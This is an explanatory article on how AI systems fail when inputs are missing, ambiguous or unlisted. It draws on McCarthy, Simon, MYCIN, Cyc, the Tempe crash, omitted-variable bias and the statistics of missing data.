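# Why AI systems fail when inputs are missing or tasks are underspecified, and how engineers guard against it

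## Well-defined tasks, open-ended tasks and what counts as an input

An artificial intelligence (AI) system turns inputs into an output. An input is anything the output ought to depend on, such as a number in a database, a sensor reading, a user's instruction or a limit on the result. Engineers build each system around a particular set of inputs, whether they write its rules by hand or train it on examples. If an input is missing or unclear, or if the designers never thought of it, the system can still produce an output that looks correct.

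The difficulty is older than machine learning and affects even very simple software. An imaginary hospital program, for example, uses a formula to set the dose of a drug from the patient's weight, age and kidney function. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a patient with weak kidneys often needs less. The formula works for most patients. But one day the kidney field is blank because the laboratory has not yet sent the result. Another day, a doctor asks for the dose of "her antibiotic" for a patient whose chart lists two. On a third day, every field is full and the request names a single drug, but the patient is pregnant and the drug is unsafe in pregnancy. The program still prints a dose because it has no field for pregnancy.

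In the last case, the program failed if its task was to give this patient a safe dose, but not if its task was to evaluate a formula, which it did correctly. Researchers have been trying to define the difference between these two kinds of task since before the field had a name.

### What makes a task well-defined

In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may run forever on an incorrect one.

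McCarthy then put this in mathematical form using Turing machines, idealized computers that work through a tape of symbols by fixed rules. If *f*ₘ(*n*) is the result that the *m*-th machine computes from the number *n*, then a well-defined problem is to find an *n* for which *f*ₘ(*n*) = *r*, given *m* and a desired result *r*. The machine *m* is the test, *n* is a candidate solution, and *r* is the result the candidate must produce. If a solution exists, a crude search can always find it by trying every number in turn, running each computation a few steps at a time so that an endless one cannot block the rest. If there is no solution, the search never stops. He compared this method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. A problem can therefore be well-defined and still hopeless in practice. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*,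 the document that gave the field its name, used almost the same definition and raised the same objection to trying all the answers in order.

McCarthy did not think that every worthwhile problem had this form. His closing remark excluded problems that have more or less satisfactory answers but no way to decide, in reasonable time, whether one could do better. In his *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) dated the work to the summer of 1952 and said that the idea had not seemed promising even then. The methods worked backwards from the test, so they used no common-sense facts and no facts about the subject. This matters for the hospital program because one can check a dose against the formula without knowing any medicine, but recognizing the danger to a pregnant patient takes a medical fact that a test of the arithmetic does not include.

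The psychologist Walter Reitman looked at open-ended tasks in the 1960s by studying a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. The composer started with hardly any requirements, mainly that the finished piece be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint, meaning one that is incompletely specified. The remaining constraints arose during the work, as each new version of the problem replaced the last.

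Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, took up Reitman's analysis. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, wrote "well structured" where McCarthy had written "well-defined", and he doubted that anyone could define the term formally. He offered instead six requirements that people had proposed at one time or another:

1. There is a definite test for a proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it.
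2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal, and every other state that it may reach or consider.
3. It can represent the moves between states, including moves that it might consider but that turn out to be illegal.
4. It can represent any knowledge about the problem that it may acquire.
5. If the task involves acting on the outside world, the solver's account of what each action does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
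6. All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.

Evaluating the dose formula meets all six requirements, but treating the patient fails several. It fails the fifth because bodies do not respond to drugs exactly as a formula predicts. It fails the fourth because a nurse who learns that the patient is pregnant has nowhere in the program to record it.

Simon then argued that even the standard examples of well structured problems fall short. A mechanical proof checker can test a proof in formal logic, but a person looking for a proof may draw an analogy with another one or reason about the logic from outside it. A solver that can bring in such resources partway through has left the original problem space. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no practicable computation finds it, so a program maximizes an approximate score meant to predict what will happen on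 the board. The opponent's reply then changes the problem. Simon concluded that choosing one move can be well structured while playing a whole game is not. Chess programs have improved enormously since 1973, but they still rely on approximate evaluation, so his argument still applies.

Being well structured is therefore a matter of degree. It also depends on the solver, because how much computation is practicable varies with the solver's power and, Simon added, its patience. A problem that defeats one solver may be easy for another that can use knowledge from a different field. Simon's collaborator Allen Newell had already asked in 1969 why the same domain can look well-defined to one solver and ill-defined to another (recounted in Aleven, Ashley and colleagues, 2006, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains*). A later paper, *Considering ill definedness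 of problem tasks under the aspect of solution space*, proposes five classes, ranging from problems with a single solution to problems whose solutions nobody can verify. The class next to the unverifiable problems contains those with many solution strategies but a way of checking the result.

Simon's most useful conclusion for people who build software is that the world mostly presents ill structured problems, which become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". Somebody prepared the hospital program's problem by reducing patient care to three numbers and a formula. Even if the formula is flawless, that person may have failed to account for pregnancy.

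Simon's main example of a task without such preparation was the design of a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget. The architect then recalls further requirements as the work reaches them. Thinking about the heating, for instance, brings to mind the lowest outdoor temperature the system must cope with. At any moment the architect faces a small, fairly well-structured problem, while the larger problem keeps changing. Simon warned that a late decision can undo a requirement met at an earlier stage, and that the architect may never think of some relevant requirement. He was still optimistic that programs could work as the architect does, without any new kind of mechanism. Some later students of design disagreed, arguing that design tasks differ in substance from puzzles.

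The practical distinction in this literature is between well-defined and open-ended tasks. A task is well-defined when the starting information, the permitted actions and the test of success are all explicit, and open-ended when the solver must find out or decide at least one of them along the way. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) describes how people doing open-ended tasks find, refine and reformulate goals and constraints as they go. Current AI systems do markedly worse on open-ended tasks, though how much worse depends on how it is measured.

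### Missing, ambiguous and unlisted

The three hospital cases are different kinds of gap. The blank kidney result is a missing input, because the task needs it and the system did not receive it. "Her antibiotic" is an ambiguous input, because the system received the words but a reasonable person could read them in two ways. Pregnancy is an unlisted variable, because it matters to the outcome but the system's design does not include it. A task is underspecified when the request leaves part of its goal, context or constraints missing or ambiguous.

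*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of large language models (LLMs), gives an exact test for missing information. The test starts with a list of variables, the rules connecting them, and the values already known. Let Ω be the set of all complete cases that fit both the rules and the known values, and let *Y*(ω) be the answer in case ω. The available information is enough to answer the question if *Y*(ω) is the same for every ω in Ω, and otherwise something is missing.

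Suppose the formula gives 100 milligrams to a patient with healthy kidneys and 50 to one with weak kidneys. If the kidney field is blank, Ω contains both kinds of patient, so both doses remain possible and the program has no basis for choosing between them. If the drug instead left the body by another route and the formula gave 100 milligrams either way, the blank field would do no harm. An empty field is therefore a missing input only for outputs that depend on it.

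Huang and colleagues also measure how much information is missing, using *k*, the smallest number of further values that will settle the answer whatever those values turn out to be. In their example, a player knows that a hidden animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to tell all four apart, so *k* is 3. If the animal is the shark, though, the question about gills is enough to identify it. The player cannot know this beforehand, so they have to judge after each reply whether to keep asking.

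The test cannot detect a missing variable that was never listed, as the example of the pregnant patient shows. Ω contains only cases that differ in the listed variables, so once weight, age and kidney function are known, every case in Ω has the same dose and the test finds nothing missing. Any check that starts from a list of variables has this limit. Simon described a similar problem for a robot in a real environment, which will keep meeting features that matter to its behaviour but that its internal picture of the world omits or distorts.

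Huang and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate problem, with some justification, because an ambiguous input contains the evidence of its own defect. Anyone who compares "her antibiotic" with the chart can see two readings, work out a dose for each, and notice that the doses differ. A survey by Aleven and colleagues describes four ways software handles "open-textured" concepts, such as *vehicle*, that have no absolute definition: it imposes a definition, asks the user for one, reasons from past cases, or ignores the difficulty. The first three at least start from an identifiable word.

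A missing input leaves no word in the text to signal the problem, so a person or program needs some independent idea of what should be there, such as a form with required fields or knowledge of the subject. A blank on a good form is easy to catch, while an ambiguous entry may be missed because a hurried reader settles on one meaning at once. Free-form requests to a language model usually have no list of required fields to check against. Huang and colleagues found that models recognize that information is missing but underestimate how much. In logic problems that lacked two necessary values, the models' estimates were too low about four times as often as they were too high.

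Missing information is even harder to notice when the model happens to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, a test of medical dialogue, a 30-billion-parameter model answered roughly 60 to 70 percent of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. Anyone who checked only whether those answers were right would have had little reason to suspect that the model lacked information.

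### Brittleness and the dispute over it

Engineers call a system brittle when it works well under certain conditions and badly outside them, often without warning. The complaint goes back to rule-based expert systems. If the designers of the hospital program fitted their formula to adults and somebody enters a newborn's weight, the program still prints a number.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most modern AI, do not clearly fit either part of the usual picture, in which performance is good on one side of a boundary and drops steeply on the other.

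His first objection was that such networks were not reliable enough even inside the boundary. Aviation safety standards allow between one failure in a thousand hours, for the least critical systems, and one in a billion, for the most critical. The best image classifiers of 2020 still failed on more than one in a hundred pictures of the kind they had trained on. Lohn calculated that a classifier processing ten images a second would need to be 99.999997 percent accurate to reach the lowest of the aviation levels. He conceded that the comparison is somewhat harsh. The standards apply to whole systems, which redundancy can make more reliable than their parts, and image classifiers already outperformed people on the benchmark.

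The second objection was that performance outside the boundary declines gradually. Lohn took a thousand images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and altered them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering parts of the picture, each at ten strengths. He ran five existing networks on the altered images without retraining them. Under one common type of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Other curves were less regular, and some dropped suddenly. Lohn also cited published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer. On clearly read news text, it got 3.1 percent of words wrong, against 5.0 percent for human transcribers. With real background noise, its error rate rose more than theirs, to 21.6 percent against 11.8, but it still got most words right.

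The networks Lohn tested were already several years old at the time, and his figures are weak evidence of how accurate present-day systems are. He did not test people on the altered images himself, and in the earlier study he cited, people did better than machines on most alterations. His first objection holds up methodologically, because calling a system brittle assumes that it performed well enough under some conditions, and one has to check that assumption against the reliability its use requires.

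The second objection is weaker for missing inputs. A smooth accuracy curve is an average over a thousand images, and the network's top answer on each image is either right or wrong, so a gradual decline can consist of abrupt failures at different strengths of blur. Blur also comes in degrees, whereas a kidney result is either on file or not. The closest thing to a missing input in Lohn's experiment was the covering of parts of the picture. Many small patches hurt every network more than one large patch that hid about the same area, so the amount of lost information did not determine the damage. His curves also record only accuracy, so they do not show whether a network gave any sign, such as lower confidence, that it had gone past the conditions it could handle.

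## Conditions and variables that nobody listed

Many of the early complaints about brittleness concerned expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, a 1970s program for advising physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But its advice on cholera was dangerous. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea the patient would probably die long before the two weeks ended.

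McCarthy explained the failure through MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables can stand for. It contained bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. A program with this ontology can pick a drug that kills an organism, but it cannot represent whether the patient will live long enough to benefit.

MYCIN's designers finished it before anyone understood Legionnaires' disease, so when a user typed in the bacterium responsible, the program returned "unrecognized response", which at least warned the user. No warning appeared for cholera, because its bacterium was on MYCIN's list. McCarthy thought a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea without being told, and he judged that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits.

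### How a rule reaches a wrong conclusion

A MYCIN rule has a pattern and an action. The program carries out the action if the pattern matches the facts in its database, and otherwise tries another rule. A simplified rule, invented here for illustration, is to recommend tetracycline for two weeks if the organism is the cholera bacterium and the patient is not allergic to the drug.

1. The physician types the name of the organism, which matches the first condition.
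2. The program searches the patient's record for a tetracycline allergy and finds no entry.
3. It counts the lack of an entry as a "no", so the second condition holds as well.
4. The rule fires, and the program prints the recommendation.

Step 3 goes wrong if nobody asked the patient about allergies. If someone did ask and the patient has none, every step is correct, but the advice is still dangerous because the rule has no condition about the fluid the patient is losing.

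The principle behind step 3 is the closed-world assumption, which *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) set out formally. If a program cannot prove a basic positive fact from its database, it takes that fact to be false. Reiter's example has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The query is who does not teach B. Ordinary logic gives no names, because the database contains no statement that anyone does *not* teach B. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d, because the program cannot prove that either of them teaches B.

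The assumption saves a great deal of work because nobody has to list the negative facts. Even this tiny school has eight negative facts and four positive ones, and in most domains the imbalance is far greater. An airline lists the flights it operates and leaves customers to conclude that no others exist. Reiter said that the method presumes total knowledge of the domain, and he thought most applications met that condition. An airline's timetable more or less meets it because the airline decides which flights exist, but a patient's allergy record does not, since a patient can have allergies that nobody has written down.

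Closed-world reasoning can also contradict itself. If a record states that an infection is either viral or bacterial, but not which, a program that can prove neither will conclude that it is neither, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a restricted kind of statement that cannot express an unresolved "either A or B". But such a database can still be incomplete, and the closed-world assumption cannot fill in a variable that nobody listed, such as the patient's fluid loss.

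### The qualification problem and default reasoning

The obvious repair is to add a condition about dehydration, but the rule also needs to check that the patient can swallow, that the pharmacy has the drug in stock, that the drug has not expired, and so on. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another, so no finite list guarantees that an action will succeed.

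He illustrated the point with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. An imaginary solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When the questioner excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat may leak or a sea monster may swallow it. Everybody else understands that the puzzle excludes these things without listing them.

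McCarthy's reply was to let a program assume that nothing interferes unless its facts show otherwise. He formalized this as circumscription. Let *A* be the known facts and let *P*(*x*) mean that *x* prevents the crossing. Circumscribing *P* adds the following principle, for any property *Q*:

if *A* still holds with *Q* in place of *P*, and everything that is *Q* is also *P*, then everything that is *P* is also *Q*.

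The only obstacles are those that the facts require. If the facts require none, *Q* can be a property that nothing has. It follows that nothing has *P* either, and the program concludes that the boat is usable. If somebody then adds that the boat has a disabling leak, the argument no longer holds and the program withdraws its conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because, unlike in ordinary logic, adding facts can invalidate a conclusion.

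McCarthy himself stated the main drawback of circumscription. Its conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, so the conclusion is a conjecture. In a puzzle one can treat it as settled, but on a real river bank one should treat it as a hypothesis and perhaps check the boat for leaks. McCarthy also considered having the program give bridges and sea monsters small probabilities instead. He answered that people usually do not think of these possibilities at all, so there is nothing to attach a probability to.

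Default reasoning can also require a lot of computation. In default logic, which Reiter proposed in 1980, a rule has the form "given α, conclude γ as long as β is consistent with everything else believed". Two such rules can block each other. For example, one rule might exclude drug B whenever drug A might be suitable, while another excludes A whenever B might be. Whichever rule the program applies first disables the other, so there are two acceptable sets of conclusions. Thomas and Vollmer, in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics*, note that *n* default rules can produce anywhere from no acceptable sets to 2ⁿ of them, which is over a million for twenty rules. Deciding whether a conclusion belongs to one of these sets, or to all of them, is presumably harder than the corresponding problems in ordinary propositional logic. Restricting the language makes the problem easier but limits what the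 rules can express.

### Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

Default reasoning still needs a stock of ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that leaks disable boats. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described a ten-year project to build a large base of facts and rules of thumb about the world by hand. They reasoned that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, and that expert systems break because they lack that general knowledge.

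The team encoded the facts stated in encyclopedia articles, then encoded what each writer had assumed the reader would know, which proved more revealing. The first article, three sentences long, was about coke, the fuel made from coal. Its writer left unsaid that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, that a fuel is typically used up when it releases its energy, and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials. The team was surprised by how often the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives. It took another example from McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, and the team had to work out why such news would have reached him.

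Lenat (1995) wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". The plan was to write knowledge by hand until the program had enough to gather more by reading text, starting in the mid-1990s. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay written as an obituary for the project, counts 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over four decades, and concludes that Cyc failed.

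Those figures work out at about seven dollars a rule, which is not much, but nobody knew how many rules would be enough. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar objection to expert systems, arguing that even when experts can state their rules, they cannot state how they tell that a rule is relevant to a particular case. Many researchers disagreed and blamed a shortage of rules and facts, according to *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM. Cyc was an unusually thorough attempt to end that shortage, and its outcome supports Dreyfus's view.

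However, it does not prove him right. Liu's verdict concerns general intelligence, a far higher standard than making one medical program less brittle. Liu also complains that Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, is secretive, which makes the narrower question hard for outsiders to judge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's approach may have failed to spread because the system was closed. Lenat did not give up on the approach. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining language models with Cyc's kind of reasoning, in which a person can audit every step.

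### When the data leave a variable out

Machine learning still has this problem. A trained model learns its rules from the data, but someone has to decide which variables the data contain.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The treatment was not an input, so the model learned its effect as an effect of asthma.

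Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for a linear model it has an exact formula. Suppose the outcome *y* depends on a listed variable *x* and an omitted variable *z*:

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cz* + *e*

Here *b* is the effect of *x* when *z* stays the same, *c* is the effect of *z*, and *e* is random error unrelated to either. Suppose also that *z* tends to vary with *x*:

*z* = *g* + *dx* + *u*

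where *u* is the part of *z* unrelated to *x*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*y* = (*a* + *cg*) + (*b* + *cd*)*x* + (*cu* + *e*)

A model that receives only *x* will therefore estimate the coefficient of *x* as *b* + *cd*. The bias, *cd*, is the effect of the omitted variable multiplied by how strongly that variable is associated with *x*. It disappears if either factor is zero, but collecting data from more patients does not reduce it.

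The sign can flip, as in this invented example. Let *x* be 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for the rest, and let *z* be 1 for patients in intensive care and 0 for the rest. Under ordinary care, 15 percent of patients without asthma die. Asthma adds 5 percentage points (*b* = 5) and intensive care subtracts 10 (*c* = −10). The hospital sends 90 percent of the asthma patients to intensive care and 10 percent of the others, so *d* = 0.8. The estimated coefficient is 5 + (−10 × 0.8) = −3, so asthma appears to lower the death rate by 3 points when it actually raises it by 5. The overall death rates differ by the same 3 points, since 15 − 1 = 14 percent of patients without asthma die and 20 − 9 = 11 percent of those with it.

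The model's forecasts are accurate for this hospital. It will also pass a test on held-out data (cases kept aside during training), because those patients received the same care. But when the hospital acts on the forecasts and sends asthma patients home, they no longer get intensive care, and their death rate is 20 percent instead of 11 percent.

The researchers of the 1990s decided not to use their neural network, although it was their most accurate model. It had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and they worried that it had learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues instead proposed a model that graphs each input's contribution separately, so that a doctor can spot the asthma term and correct it. This works well if the error looks absurd. If the hospital in the example had sent only half of its asthma patients to intensive care, *d* would be 0.4 and the coefficient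 would be +1. A doctor could easily miss that error, because the coefficient has the right sign even though it is only a fifth of the true effect.

### When the data do not settle what to rely on

A model can also fail even when the data include every important variable, because several different rules may fit the data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score similarly on held-out data but behave differently once deployed.

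"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" introduces underspecification with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is how long the infection lasts. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and *D* separately. Suppose one fitted model has β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10 days, and another has β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early weeks equally well. In the first model, each early case leads to 3 more (β × *D*), and about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, each early case leads to 1.4 more, and less than 5 percent is infected at the peak. A health service that planned for the second could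 have more than six times as many patients at the peak as it expected.

D'Amour and colleagues then showed that the same thing happens in practice. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, identical except for the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the network's starting values and the order of the training images. The copies performed almost the same on the ordinary test set, averaging about 76 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20 percent and the standard deviation rose to more than 2 points. They found a similar problem in models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. These models performed alike on the usual test but differently on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

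These models date from 2020, so the figures show little about how accurate current classifiers are, but the reasoning does not depend on the models' age. The training process did not include the requirement that a model work with a new camera, so how well each model met it depended on the random seed. Engineers can test for such requirements once they have thought of them, which again means listing them.

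Later work has found the same weakness in the prompts that developers write for language models. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined requirements that matter to users but that a developer's prompt leaves out. Models guessed these requirements correctly in 41.1 percent of cases. But prompts that omitted them were twice as likely to produce worse results when the model or wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 percent. Changing the model version thus had much the same effect as changing the random seed had in 2020.

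### Whether pretrained models fill the gaps

The 41.1 percent also supports a more hopeful view, that large pretrained models now supply much of the background knowledge that Lenat's team tried to type in. The models learn from text in which people constantly rely on that knowledge, so nobody has to write it down as rules.

An early model's answers gave this view little support. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) describe a 2020 exchange in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. It then said that the questioner's foot has two eyes and a blade of grass has one. Chanda and Banerjee drew nearly the same lesson as Lenat and called for repositories of obvious truths that nobody has bothered to put on the internet.

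GPT-3 is several generations old, so it would be a mistake to judge current models by it. Yang and colleagues' result is better evidence, as is the medical test in which a model answered most cases correctly from incomplete opening information. Both show models filling in conditions that nobody gave them, though neither shows that they do so dependably. Such studies are also biased, because researchers can only score a model on the unstated requirements they managed to list. It is much harder to measure how often models supply conditions that the researchers didn't think of either.

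Knowledge also doesn't help if the rest of the system has no way to use it. Chanda and Banerjee describe a driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas that stopped when a delivery truck began reversing across its path. The truck kept coming and scraped the shuttle. A human driver would have sounded the horn, but the designers had not enabled the software to do so in this situation. The attendant could not sound it either, because company policy required the manual controller to be locked in a storage compartment. The truck driver told investigators that he had assumed the shuttle would stop at a reasonable distance, and that someone could stop it if need be.

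### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The sensors worked, and the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. But its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian, switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly lost the record of her steady movement across the road. It recognized that a collision was imminent only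 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent hard braking at false alarms, and that used up most of the remaining time.

The Safety Board named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause; she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. An attentive operator might well have prevented the death despite the gap in the software's design.

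Uber's engineers knew that people cross roads between crosswalks, so the gap is hard to blame on a lack of common sense. A modern language model could also have supplied that fact. But to help Herzberg, it had to be built into the part of the software that predicted her path.

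## What a trained model does when a value is missing

The hospital program had no field for pregnancy, but it did have one for the kidney result, which was blank that day. A value can be missing because nobody ordered the test, because the patient refused it, or because a software fault lost the result. Most learning methods cannot run with a blank field because their arithmetic needs a number in every one. Somebody has to decide what to put there, both during training and in use, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of model.

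### The best prediction from what is left

Suppose a model has *d* inputs, *X* = (*X*₁, …, *X*_d), and predicts an outcome *Y*. The missingness pattern *M* is a list of *d* zeros and ones, with a 1 for each absent input. If the inputs are weight, age and a kidney result, in that order, a record missing only the kidney result has *M* = (0, 0, 1). There are 2^*d* possible patterns, which is 8 for three inputs and more than a million for twenty.

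A common way to score predictions is by squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Under this score the best possible prediction is

*f*\*(*X*_obs, *M*) = E[*Y* | *X*_obs, *M*]

where *X*_obs stands for the observed inputs. It is the average outcome among all cases with the same observed values and the same pattern. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, point out that this amounts to 2^*d* separate functions, one for each subset of inputs that might be present. Even if a single simple formula links *Y* to the complete inputs, the best prediction from incomplete ones can need a different formula for every pattern.

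A small invented example shows this. Let *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂, where *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two blood tests that tend to rise and fall together. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and they are jointly normal. Assume for now that results go missing by pure accident. Among patients with a given *X*₁, the average *X*₂ is then 0.8·*X*₁, and individual patients vary around that average with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The four patterns need these predictions:

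| Observed | Best prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | *X*₁ + *X*₂ | 0 |
| *X*₁ only | 1.8·*X*₁ | 0.36 |
| *X*₂ only | 1.8·*X*₂ | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 3.60 |

When *X*₂ is missing, the weight on *X*₁ rises from 1 to 1.8 because *X*₁ is now used to estimate the effect of *X*₂ as well as its own. Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson (2022), in *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values*, prove the general result for normally distributed inputs and a linear outcome. The best weights on the observed inputs are their usual weights plus a correction, which depends on how strongly the observed inputs vary with the missing ones and on the missing inputs' own weights. Here the correction is 0.8 × 1.

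Suppose a model trained on complete records computes *X*₁ + *X*₂, and a patient's *X*₂ is missing. If the software fills in the mean, which is 0, the prediction is just *X*₁, and the average squared error is the variance of *X*₂, 1.00. If it fills in 0.8·*X*₁ instead, the prediction is 1.8·*X*₁ and the error falls to 0.36. For a patient with *X*₁ = 2, the two predictions are 2.0 and 3.6. Filling in the mean makes predictions too low on average for patients with a high *X*₁ and too high for those with a low *X*₁, and the average error is largest for patients whose *X*₁ is furthest from the mean.

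### Why the value is missing

In the example, the value was missing by accident, but a blank in a medical record usually has a reason. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three cases, and his names for them are still standard.

- Data are missing completely at random if the pattern has nothing to do with any of the values, so that P(*M* | *X*) = P(*M*). A technician drops a tube of blood.
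- Data are missing at random if the pattern depends only on values that are observed, so that P(*M* | *X*) = P(*M* | *X*_obs). A clinic measures bone density only in patients over 65, and it records everyone's age.
- Data are missing not at random if the pattern depends on values that are themselves missing. Some patients are too ill to take a breathing test, so the worst results never reach the record.

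The name "missing at random" is misleading, since the clinic's rule involves no chance. The clinic's data fit this case because age completely explains the gaps. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, illustrate the difference with a survey that asks about income. The answers are missing at random if older people are less willing to answer and the survey records age, but missing not at random if rich people are less willing to answer.

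In the third case, even a good estimate from the other inputs can be badly wrong. Suppose the laboratory in the example reports *X*₂ only when it is above average. A patient with *X*₁ = 2 and no *X*₂ must then have a below-average *X*₂, which is rare for such a high *X*₁. The expected *X*₂ is therefore about −0.2, and the best prediction of *Y* is about 1.8. Filling in 0.8·*X*₁ gives 3.6, twice as much. Filling in the mean gives 2.0, which happens to be closer.

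An engineer cannot tell from the data alone which case applies, so someone has to find out how the clinic decides whom to test. *The Missing Indicator Method* (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022) notes that a statistical test to distinguish the second case from the third would need the missing values.

Statisticians mostly use the three cases when estimating a quantity, such as the effect of a drug. For prediction, it is often more useful to ask whether the pattern of missing values helps predict the outcome. Van Ness and colleagues call missingness informative when *M* and *Y* are statistically dependent. Because the training data contain both, engineers can check for this dependence directly, which they cannot do for Rubin's cases.

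### Filling in the blank

The simplest approach is to fill in a default, a fixed number such as zero or the average, whenever a value is missing. Statistics textbooks warn that this distorts the data, and the worked example shows how large the error can be, but the model in that example had never seen a filled-in value during training. Josse and colleagues proved that if the engineer fills in the constant before training, a sufficiently flexible model approaches the best possible predictions as the data grow, provided the missingness is uninformative. Le Morvan and colleagues extended this result to nearly any way of filling in missing values and to all three of Rubin's cases.

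The example makes this result plausible. A measured *X*₂ is almost never exactly 0, so if the software writes 0 into every blank, a flexible model can learn to treat 0 as a code for "missing". It can then predict 1.8·*X*₁ when *X*₂ is 0 and *X*₁ + *X*₂ otherwise. The resulting function has a jump at *X*₂ = 0. For a patient with *X*₁ = 2, the model should predict 3.6 when *X*₂ is 0 and 2.01 when *X*₂ is 0.01. Such jumps are hard for learning algorithms to fit, and the proof assumes unlimited data.

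A less flexible model cannot make the jump at all. If half of the training records lack *X*₂ by accident and the software fills in 0, the best linear model is about 1.59·*X*₁ + 0.53·*X*₂. Its squared error is 0.40 for patients without *X*₂, close to the best possible 0.36. But for patients with both results, the error is 0.12 when it should be zero, because the model was also fitted to other patients' incomplete records.

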